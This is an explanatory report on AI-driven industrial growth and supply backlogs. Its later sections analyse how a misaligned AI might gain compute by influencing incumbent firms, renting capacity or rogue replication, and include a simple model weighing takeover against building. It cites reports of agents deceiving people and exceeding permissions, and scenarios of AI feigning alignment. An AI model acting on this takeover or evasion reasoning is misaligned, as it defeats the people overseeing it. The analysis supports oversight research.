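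A larger weakness of the factory calculation is that it treats everything American manufacturers make, including food, medicine and clothes, as if it could be used to build new factories.

### The fastest growth an economy could sustain

Binder avoids this problem by tracking what each industry needs from the others. The idea is easiest to follow in an economy with only one product, a machine that makes more machines:

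growth rate = yearly output of machines ÷ stock of machines − share that wears out each year

If 100 machines make 90 new ones a year and 11 wear out, their number grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. New machines start making others as soon as they are finished, so the growth compounds continuously and the number doubles in about 11 months (the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69, divided by 0.79 gives the time in years).

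Industries depend on one another's products. Steelmakers, for example, need machines that are themselves made of steel. In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses American government tables of what 398 sectors buy from one another, along with data on their equipment and how fast it wears out, to look for the fastest rate at which all the sectors could grow together if robots and computers replaced every worker and all output went into further growth. To reach that rate, the economy would need a different mix of industries, with machinery making up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction 20% instead of 5%.

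Each row of the table adds an assumption to the rows above it. Doubling times are in brackets.

| Assumption | Emergency use: plants staffed day and night, with normal stoppages | Every plant runs every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 0.85 a year (10 months) | 1.38 a year (6 months) |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
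| Equipment takes 1 month to become useful, and structures take 6 | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Before allowing for consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years if plants run at emergency levels and in nine months if they never stop. Binder thinks a robot economy's doubling time would fall between the two.

Longer construction slows this growth but doesn't stop it. If materials go into a structure an average of two years before it becomes useful, the growth rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.49, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 17. Builders use some materials early and some late, so a two-year average corresponds to roughly four years of construction.

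Waiting also reduces the benefit of better machines. In the one-product economy, let r be the number of machines that each machine makes in a year and τ the years before a new one starts work. If nothing wears out, the growth rate g satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

If r is 0.8 and there is no wait, the economy grows at 0.8 a year. A two-year wait lowers that to 0.38. If AI doubled what each machine could make, growth would double to 1.6 with no wait, but would rise only to 0.54 with the two-year wait.

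Binder leaves the backlogs for turbines and transformers out of these delays, because a backlog depends on how many orders came first, not on how long the work takes. The more detailed version of the model also assumes that permits take no time. Leaving out backlogs is reasonable for an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, since it would have enough turbine factories to fill its orders. But it makes these delays a poor guide to how long a buyer who joins today's queue would wait.

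### Starting with today's factories

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the current mix of US industries. Much of the economy produces services and consumer goods, and few factories make the machines that other factories need. Binder works out the fastest way to change this mix without reducing what people consume. Energy grows the slowest of the important sectors because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital.

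| Energy output compared with today | Factories used as they are now | Emergency use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 4 times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| 8 times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These times exclude construction. With a half-year construction delay and half of all output reinvested, the first doubling at emergency use takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. The first takes longer because the economy has to make machine tools before it can make much else.

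All these times are measured from the point when machines can already do every job. Binder says the early years could be slower than the model shows, because investors might take time to redirect their money and the first automated building crews would still be learning. If companies had already moved toward automation by then, the change would be quicker.

A small investor might start the process too. In a simpler version of the model, investors who put 13% of the country's income into automated factories double total output in about five years. If they invest 0.1%, about $30 billion a year, doubling still takes only about twelve years, because most of the growth comes from factories building more factories. But this assumes the investors can buy the first machines without waiting.

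The model probably overstates how easily production of the equipment with the longest waits could start to grow. It divides the economy into 71 sectors, one of which covers all machinery, from tractors to gas turbines and chipmaking tools. Machinery output doubles within months in the model, but a tractor factory can't help Zeiss polish mirrors for an EUV machine. Binder also assumes that all growth in supply comes from inside the United States, which doesn't make EUV machines and still relies on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips.

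### What happened when demand jumped before

Past emergencies show how fast production can grow when people are in charge and money is no obstacle. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares yearly growth in output before and after several sudden jumps in demand. A figure of 2.8 means each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
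|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | About 4.7 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

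Denain and Rivière think the best guide for robots is a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 times. Synthetic rubber production grew much faster, but it started from almost nothing, and the United States still needed four years to build the industry, even with enormous government funding. Unlike rubber makers, aircraft and tank makers could take over car factories and their workers.

Suppose a jump in demand of this kind reached GE Vernova in January 2027. The company plans to raise output from 20 to 30 GW a year over about four years, so each year's output is about 1.11 times the last. With the speed-up, it would be 1.55 to 2.4 times the last. If new production lines took two years to build, output would follow the existing plan until the end of 2028 and then grow at the faster rate. The company would finish the 130 GW it expects to have under contract at the end of 2026 in a little over three to just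 under four years, instead of five. The customer at the back of the queue would save at most two years, and only if the blade foundries kept up.

Robot production faces a similar delay because factories take time to build. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money is not a constraint, and over two years in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

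Gears are the scarcest robot part. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each large joint needs a precise set of gears, called a reducer, to turn speed into force. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so existing suppliers could equip at most 500,000 robots a year even if nobody else bought any. Each robot also needs four reducers of another type, and the world makes 2 million of those a year, which gives the same limit. That limit is still about 30 times the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025.

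This limit would probably rise quickly. Making reducers takes micrometer precision rather than the nanometer precision of chipmaking, and it doesn't require the extremely clean air of a chip fab. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. When they also account for factories, they find 5 to 10 million humanoids a year plausible by the end of 2030. More dexterous hands could slow this because they might triple the number of reducers per robot.

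### How far apart are the two sides?

Denain and Rivière expect output of established robot types, such as factory arms, to double every 10 to 16 months after a jump in demand, which is close to the nine to 14 months Binder gives for the whole economy. But a single industry can grow that fast by taking steel, workers and buildings from others, as tank makers took them from carmakers. If every industry grows at once, there are no others to take from, so the whole economy could keep up that pace only if robots built the factories and the next robots.

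Denain and Rivière mostly set aside that possibility and that of superhuman AI directing the work. They assume ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and expect robots to help build robots only after companies have deployed many of them. Their study is therefore the better guide to the first two or three years, but weak evidence against Binder's forecast for later years.

It is harder to settle whether chips limit the rest. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy, not computing, is the tightest sector with current technology. It calculates that the equipment behind computing can produce enough to replace itself in about ten days. This figure is a ratio of costs, so it leaves out the half year it takes to make a single accelerator. An input with a small share of costs can also still hold up production, as Nittobo's cheap glass cloth shows. Binder accepts that chips,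 robots and complex machinery could prove tighter limits than energy.

Whether highly capable AI would shorten the waits depends heavily on how much computing an artificial worker needs. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight of Nvidia's H100-class chips could replace about 130 workers. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100s at the start of 2027, they could replace 650 million workers, far more than any factory boom would need at first. But the estimate relies on a guess by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith about the computing needed to match a human brain, and his plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. If the true need is 100 times higher, the same chips could replace only 6.5 million workers. Other users already occupy most of those chips, so chip output would limit the boom from the beginning.

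Economists have a more general reason to expect slow growth. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that "weak links" would restrain a growth explosion. A weak link is a task that improves slowly but that production can't do without, so it limits total output, just as the scarcest part limits how many turbines can be built. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short.

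This answer is good when most people can learn the remaining task, but much weaker when the task is casting single-crystal blades or running a new chip process. Only a few thousand people may know how to do such work, and most of the freed workers couldn't learn it quickly. AI could learn these skills too, but mostly inside the factories that have them, so the factories' owners would first have to give it access.

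The two sides also make different assumptions about institutions. Binder argues that regulation would slow automated industry but not stop it, because the profits would be enormous and a neighboring state or country would allow it. China's quick approvals support this, but in 2026 American voters were moving toward tighter control of data centers. Relocating also works better for factories than for the parts they need, since a country that allowed automated factories would still need a Dutch export license to buy an EUV machine.

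### Which waits could more thinking cut?

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how hard particular technologies would be for it to build. The table is therefore a rough judgment. It covers AI that can do any mental work but doesn't yet have many robots.

| Wait | What AI could shorten | What would still take time |
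|---|---|---|
| Permits and grid connections | Applications, engineering studies and legal checks | Notice periods, hearings, votes, new power lines |
| Moving a chip design to another fab | Most of the design work | Making and testing the first chips |
| Raising yield in a new fab | The number of test wafers needed | Months to make each wafer |
| Approving a new blade foundry | Planning tests and finding flaws | Thousands of hours of running the blades |
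| Skilled labor | Training, by guiding beginners step by step | Physical work, until there are enough robots |
| Building a factory | Schedules, errors and late deliveries | Curing concrete and furnace linings, installing machines |
| A delivery slot or a share of TSMC's output | The search for someone willing to give one up | Another buyer's wait, which gets longer |

AI could save the most time on waits in which people mainly read, calculate and write to one another. When a developer leaves the queue for a grid connection, for example, capable AI could redo the grid operator's study in hours. But opponents of a project could also use AI to write better objections, and a county would still need to give proper notice of a hearing.

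AI could save time in a fab by learning more from each experiment. Suppose engineers need twelve rounds of test wafers to reach a good yield, and each round takes three months, so the work takes three years. If AI learned three times as much from each round, they would need only four rounds and finish in one year. Even if one round were enough, it would still take three months.

AI could also avoid some waits by redesigning equipment. Binder suggests that a fast-growing economy should build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine's later years matter little once there are many more machines. A turbine maker could design its turbines to run cooler so that more foundries could cast the blades, though the turbines would burn more gas. The company would still have to test the new design, and lenders would have to accept it.

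Robots could eventually shorten the physical work too, though manufacturers would first have to make them. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks crews of robots working day and night could finish most large structures in three to six months.

Until then, demand would probably grow faster than supply. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. Take the maker that finishes 20 machines a year and has 100 on order. If AI immediately raises its output to 30 a year but new orders rise from 20 a year to 60, the maker has 160 machines on order after two years. A new customer then waits 5.3 years instead of five, even though the factory is making 50% more machines.

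## Would a misaligned AI buy capacity or take over those who have it?

A misaligned AI that wanted a lot of computing power soon would have good reason to seek influence over a company that already had it, because ordering its own would take years. Renting small amounts would be even quicker. In early 2026, though, AI agents inside the leading companies couldn't have kept a large unauthorized operation going once their company tried hard to stop it.

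### The argument

An AI that wants power soon has reason to gain control of an incumbent, a firm that already owns capacity or holds delivery slots, instead of ordering from suppliers. New capacity takes years to arrive, while incumbents have working machines and connected sites. The longer the AI waits, the more likely it is that someone finds it or a rival overtakes it.

The supply backlogs in late 2026 support the first two steps. Even a newcomer with $300 billion would have only about 2% of the world's AI computing power after three years.

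The online essay *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* comes closest to making the rest of the argument. It argues that an AI that has escaped from its developer has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs, for example, make the AI easier to find. Balancing the three tasks takes time, during which AIs with plenty of computing power keep improving. The essay concludes that an escaped AI would be at a disadvantage against one that pretends to be aligned and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company. Forethought adds that hardware matters because many routes to an AI takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure.

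The essay attributes the delay to the need to hide, not to queues for turbines or chips, so the role of backlogs is an inference. The essay doesn't estimate how long the delay would last.

A simple model shows how much a backlog could matter. Let h be the chance each year that someone stops the AI or a rival overtakes it. Building new capacity takes T years. Gaining control of an incumbent takes t years, but the attempt has an additional chance c of failing outright. Building then succeeds with probability (1 − h)^T and taking control with probability (1 − c)(1 − h)^t, so taking control is the better bet if

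c < 1 − (1 − h)^(T − t)

The table shows the highest chance of failure at which the attempt is still worth making, if gaining control takes one year.

| Yearly risk of waiting | Building takes 2 years | Building takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% |

If the yearly risk is 20%, a five-year wait makes trying to take control worthwhile even if the attempt will probably fail. If the risk is 5%, building is better unless the attempt is over 80% likely to work. The model assumes that both routes lead to the same amount of power, and nobody knows the true risk.

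Competition between AI companies probably makes waiting riskier than some authors expected. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. The same group, the AI Futures Project, estimated in early 2026 that the real lead among the top American companies was zero to two months (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). An AI that waited five years for a turbine would have to compete with many newer models.

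### Four ways to get capacity

| Route | Time | Money | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order new capacity | 2–3 years for $3 billion of computing, 5 or more for $300 billion | The full price | Suppliers, grid operators, local officials |
| Rent | Days for a few hundred chips, about a month for a whole data center at best | From thousands of dollars to billions a month | The owner |
| Buy an incumbent lawfully | About 6–18 months | Billions to trillions | Shareholders, directors, regulators |
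| Gain influence over an incumbent | Unknown, about half a year in AI 2027 | Possibly very little | Managers and staff, who may not realize what they are agreeing to |

The last route can be gradual. An AI that plans a company's research or advises its managers already affects how the company uses its machines. Astral Codex Ten's *Tales of Takeover in CCF World* describes people handing over more and more of the economy to AI assistants, partly because they fear falling behind competitors who do the same. In such a world, there might never be a moment when the AIs "go rogue".

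### What slows a lawful purchase

An AI can't legally own shares, so people or companies would have to buy an incumbent on its behalf. In the United States, three sets of rules would draw attention to the buyer.

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of voting shares in a public company generally has to report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission within five business days. The filing identifies the buyer, the source of the money and the purpose of the purchase. Investors who don't want control can often file a shorter form.

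Merger review applies to both public and private companies. For most deals above roughly $130 million, both sides must notify the federal competition authorities and then usually wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more information, the investigation often takes about a year. Nvidia announced in September 2020 that it would buy the chip designer Arm, and gave up 17 months later because regulators objected.

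If the buyer is foreign, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review the deal. It has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The parties can withdraw and refile, so the process may take much longer. Nippon Steel needed 18 months to buy U.S. Steel and had to give the American government a say in some of the company's decisions.

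Congress didn't write these rules with AI buyers in mind. Officials review purchases for their effects on competition and national security, and might approve one without learning that an AI was behind it. Still, the rules force buyers to identify themselves and often give officials and journalists months to ask questions.

Some incumbents can't be bought at any price if their controlling shareholders refuse to sell. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, and a Dutch foundation can help ASML block a hostile takeover.

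### What published scenarios assume about hardware

An AI that already works inside a company with capacity doesn't need to buy it. An earlier takeover story, Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, starts with such an AI. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex, then uses many copies of it to automate research.

OpenBrain's misaligned model, Agent-4, doesn't try to escape from its data center either. As long as it appears aligned, the company trusts it with more work, including designing its successor. AI 2027 explains in a footnote that the risks of escaping, such as someone eventually noticing, seem to outweigh the benefits. It also gives three reasons why this could be wrong. The AI might find it hard to give its successor the goals it wants. A company in a race might respond weakly even if it caught the AI. And copies outside the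 data center could act faster, because they wouldn't need human approval.

Both endings of the scenario rely heavily on existing capacity. In the more hopeful one, the president uses the Defense Production Act to make five rival companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The transfer requires no new chips, but it works only because the rivals' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In the other ending, the American and Chinese governments waive regulations in special zones, where AI directs workers as they convert existing factories to make robots.

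The scenario's hardware assumptions come partly from Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*. The table sets some of the assumptions beside later evidence.

| Assumption in 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| 40 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2026 | About 40 million, extrapolating from Epoch AI's figures |
| Packaging and memory limit chip output through 2027, but wafers don't | TSMC is short of leading-edge wafers too |
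| The leading company's share of computing grows from 5% in 2024 to 20% in 2027 | OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025 |
| A million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | Denain and Rivière think 5–10 million humanoids a year are plausible by the end of 2030 |

Dean was about right on the amount of computing but wrong about wafers. AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm output in 2023, so TSMC seemed to have plenty of room for more. AI 2027's robot forecast looks too fast, although it counts every kind of robot and assumes superintelligent AI is in charge.

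The forecast calculates electricity demand from the number of chips. Demand rises from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW in 2027, an increase equal to about half of what the world's gas turbine factories can make in a year. AI 2027 itself gives 38 GW for 2026. With either figure, a power shortage could slow OpenBrain's growth, but it would slow a newcomer more because OpenBrain already has powered sites.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that AI agents might set up an unauthorized deployment and scale up harmful capabilities on their developer's own servers. The evaluation group METR assessed this risk at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR used the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

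According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Agents often deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish a hard task, but METR knew of no extreme actions aimed at gaining long-term power outside artificial tests. This is good evidence against an imminent takeover from inside, but weaker evidence about models released since then. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

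### Could the AI rent, wait or make do with less?

A misaligned AI might be able to rent enough capacity without controlling an incumbent. In what researchers call rogue replication, an AI escapes from its developer, earns money and pays for hardware to run more copies of itself. For $20 million it could rent 760 H100s for a year, or 95 servers of eight chips. If Binder is right that one such server can replace about 130 workers, the 95 servers would do the work of more than 12,000 people. That could be enough to run a business or influence politics.

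An AI would be much less secure renting computing than owning it, because owners can cut off a customer they distrust. Training a better model also takes far more chips than running copies of an existing one. A commenter on *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* replied that a large training run needn't expose the AI, because small labs already do them without revealing any details. The author answered that data center providers presumably know who their customers are. Both are probably right, since a lab can keep a training run secret from the public even if its data center provider knows about it.

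Better algorithms weaken the case for taking over those who already have capacity if the AI needs only a certain level of ability, but they weaken it much less if the AI has to stay ahead of rivals with far more chips.

A patient AI could order its own equipment and wait. AI 2027 says its later model, Agent-5, cares much more about reliability than speed, because it would lose very little by starting to colonize space a few years late. But Agent-5 waits inside the company, where people trust it and give it more to do. Waiting is riskier for an AI outside the company, which might run out of money or fall behind newer models before its equipment arrives. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months can't wait, unless it can pass its goals on to its successor.

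Misaligned AIs might also prefer to get rich legally. Astral Codex Ten describes a future in which many AIs with different goals keep something like capitalism and democracy because it suits them. Kokotajlo gave something like this only about a 5% chance of working. The arrangement depends on the AIs continuing to need one another's cooperation and still including people in it.

### How much control does a company's leadership have?

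Taking over a company's leadership wouldn't necessarily give an AI control of the company's machines. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to decide, but it couldn't run the company without its employees. A chip factory depends on even more people, including thousands of engineers and outside suppliers of parts and chemicals. Courts can also freeze a company's assets, and a government can order it to shut down a data center.

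These checks work only if people realize that something is wrong. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 gains influence through ordinary lobbying and office politics, and its human overseers keep approving what it recommends. It still avoids an open coup in late 2027, because people could probably "pull the plug". The danger grows as officials come to depend on its advice and stop wanting to turn it off. Nobody knows how quickly that would happen in reality, but it could happen without the AI owning any shares.

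### Which AI should people worry about?

Backlogs are a reason to worry less about an AI that suddenly becomes rich. It would struggle to turn its money into a large share of the world's computing within a year or two, and people would have that time to notice and respond. This is less reassuring if a small amount of rented computing is enough for its plans.

The backlogs are also a reason to worry more about AI inside companies that already have the chips. In mid-2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing to run its AI research staff. If a real company had 11% of the world's computing, as OpenAI did at the end of 2025, that 6% would be about 0.7% of the world total. The newcomer with $300 billion would have half that share at the end of its first year. The AI staff would be using those chips for the company's work, though, and diverting many of them would risk detection.

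Controlling an AI company could still be worth less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. An AI that depended on the chips Anthropic leases from SpaceX would need SpaceX to keep supplying them, so it would be more secure inside a company that owns its data centers, such as Google or Amazon.

Even there, an AI trying to expand would face the same backlogs as everyone else. It would have the company's existing chips and its places in the queue for new equipment, but no turbine factory or EUV machines. Until that equipment arrived, it would depend on people who could still cut the power, so monitoring AI inside these companies would be especially valuable during those years.

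## Would suppliers notice a large unknown buyer?

Suppliers would almost certainly notice a newcomer that ordered billions of dollars' worth of turbines or chips, but they might not find out who was behind it. A seller that became suspicious might also keep selling for months. Smugglers have probably taken several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China despite American export controls. Large turbines are much harder to divert, but an AI that rents its computing doesn't need to order turbines.

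### Why a large order stands out

In the earlier example, the newcomer with $300 billion opens 5.3 GW of data centers in 2031. If it powered them with GE Vernova's large turbines, it would need at least 14 and would pay about $700 million in deposits. GE Vernova has only about 100 turbine customers, with an average of roughly 1.2 GW each under contract, so a buyer this large would stand out.

A turbine order also leads to years of contact. Lenders check the buyer's finances, the maker's engineers need details of the fuel and the site, and air permit applications and rezoning hearings are public. But some of this comes late. When a buyer reserves a turbine before choosing a site, the maker may at first know little beyond who is paying.

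Much smaller orders for chips can draw attention too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes a broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, so big that Nvidia had to send staff to inspect the site. Epoch AI nonetheless lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled into China.

### What satellites can and can't show

Satellite images are good for tracking a known data center. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check announcements about a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, said in October 2024 that work had begun, and a free image taken the day before the announcement confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations.

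Analysts can also use images to roughly estimate a site's power use by counting the cooling units outside. For xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, this method gave an estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure was 300. Images can also help enforce permits. After the dispute over xAI's gas turbines, a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines at the site, within the permitted 15.

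Satellite images don't show which chips a building holds, and a building full of B200s has almost three times the computing power of one that uses the same electricity to run A100s. The Federation of American Scientists also found satellite images poorly suited to discovering unknown data centers, and its guidance covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. The newcomer with $3 billion, who builds 80 megawatts, would be close to that minimum. Images don't identify a site's users either. For example, Colossus 1 probably looked much the same from above after Anthropic rented it.

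### What sellers and governments check

American rules require exporters to trace the final users of their products, according to *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* by C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade. Since 2022, exporters have needed a license to send the most powerful chips to China, and for most of that time officials refused applications by default. Since January 2026, officials have considered applications for some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists customer checks and independent testing in the United States among the conditions.

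Until recently these controls covered shipping a chip but not renting it out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, decided in 2009 that they didn't apply to cloud computing and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Large rentals still became public. In October 2026, Downing reported in *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* that Tencent, a Chinese company, was renting the chips in Southeast Asia for five years. Neither company had disclosed which chips they were.

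The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and extended the controls to many such rentals. A seller now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center anywhere in the world that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Sellers and data centers must check their customers' direct and indirect owners. A data center that already supplies this much computing power to such companies has 90 days to get a license.

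Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of calculations per second, by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 does almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore roughly 760 H100s, which cost about $20 million to rent for a year.

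The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Shipments to buyers with American parent companies don't need a license, but the exporter has to report them.

None of this would do much to identify a misaligned AI, because the ownership checks concern particular countries. An American company needs no export license to buy chips for use in the United States. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify who uses their servers to train AI, as banks verify their customers. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, call that proposal effectively dead. They add that several companies often share a data center, and that landlords rarely advertise who the other tenants are.

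Turbine and transformer makers have to avoid customers under sanctions, but sanctions lists include only people and companies that officials already know about.

### Evidence from chip smuggling

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026). C4ADS found that the company has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI say Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found machines containing only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites.

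The other 50,000 chips aren't proof of smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that chips often stay in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installs them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof against it but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

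NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that at the same hearing, Huang publicly accepted for the first time that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed the supply chain, saying the chips are diverted several sales after they leave Nvidia. He had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to it until June 2025, at least five months later. By then Nvidia's inspectors had the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look at some of the boxes.

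In the largest criminal case so far, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, though it alleges that most of the orders from the customer involved went there. It also alleges that the customer couldn't have stored or used as many servers as it bought, which a visit to its premises might have revealed. Officials put a hold on shipments to this customer long before they made the charges public.

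In public records, C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together these come to about 0.3% of Megaspeed's imports, though C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the problem.

### How many chips has nobody noticed?

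Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had taken computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

- **Chips leaving legal trade.** Epoch AI added up the known allegations, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents, almost 90% of them from the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. It reduced this for claims that might be false and chips that might not have arrived, then increased it for cases that nobody had detected. The median was 530,000.
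- **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that don't go through dealers. The median was 700,000.

The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Before any other adjustment, the 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if they had caught 80% of it, or 2.8 million if they had caught 10%. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. Its central guess of 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

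Known cases can't settle whether suppliers would notice a large unknown buyer, because they leave out purchases that nobody noticed. The dealer estimate is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the detection rate, but it relies on what a few reporters could learn about a secretive market.

Even the central estimate is more than twice the 280,000 H100-equivalents that the newcomer with $300 billion has at the end of its first year. But the smuggled chips went to many buyers over two years, and some dealers sold only dozens a month. The evidence shows that smugglers can get chips past the controls, but not that one unknown buyer could gather hundreds of thousands of them in one place without anyone noticing.

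### Would a suspicious seller act?

Sellers earn money from an order whether or not they know who is behind it. Under the November rule, a seller needs a license for a data center's chips only if it has "knowledge" of how the data center will use them. American export law counts deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but prosecutors still have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

Backlogs should make sellers more willing to turn away suspicious buyers. Suppose an order is worth $1 billion, of which $300 million is profit. A seller with idle factories loses that profit if it refuses the order, but a seller with a long queue can give the slot to the next customer and lose only the extra that the suspicious buyer had offered, perhaps $50 million. This incentive isn't always enough, since Nvidia was already short of chips when it was selling to Megaspeed. Employees' interests may also differ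 from their company's, as prosecutors allege happened at Supermicro.

Chips are especially hard to trace because they are small and valuable, and traders resell them. The servers in the Supermicro case cost about $31,000 per chip. Downing reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300s reached $2.8 million in November 2026. Large gas turbines are also resold, but they are easier to trace because the maker normally learns where they are when the new owner needs parts or an overhaul.

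A supplier that notices its turbines have been diverted may not be able to stop their use. Siemens sold four turbines for a power plant in southern Russia, and in 2017 it confirmed that they had ended up in Crimea, where European sanctions barred such equipment. Siemens went to court and the European Union added more sanctions, but power plants in Crimea began generating electricity with the turbines in 2018.

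### Could order books give early warning?

A long backlog could give governments years to investigate a buyer before its equipment arrived. The times below are based on the waits a new buyer would face in late 2026.

| What the buyer wants | Who would know | Time before it can be used |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbine | Maker, lenders, permit officials, neighbors | 4.5–7 years |
| Large transformer | Maker, grid operator | 2–3 years |
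| Data center costing $3 billion | Builders, utility, local officials | 2–3 years |
| Chips for an existing site | Nvidia or a server maker, sometimes only a reseller | 0.5–1 year |
| Rented chips | Cloud company | Days to a few months |

Turbine makers also have few enough customers for officials to examine each one. If a check wrongly flagged 5% of honest buyers, it would produce about five false alarms among GE Vernova's roughly 100 turbine customers, but 5,000 among a cloud company's 100,000 business customers. Unfortunately, an AI in a hurry has the most reason to avoid the orders that are easiest to check.

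People have proposed several ways to collect better information, and each has costs.

| Proposal | What it would add | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter customer checks | The real owners and users behind an order | Slower sales, and honest customers have to hand over private information |
| A registry of advanced chips | The owner and location of each chip, including after resale | The cost of tracking millions of chips, and a leak would expose companies' computing power |
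| Reports of orders above a set size | Early notice of very large projects | Order books contain trade secrets, and smaller purchases go unreported |

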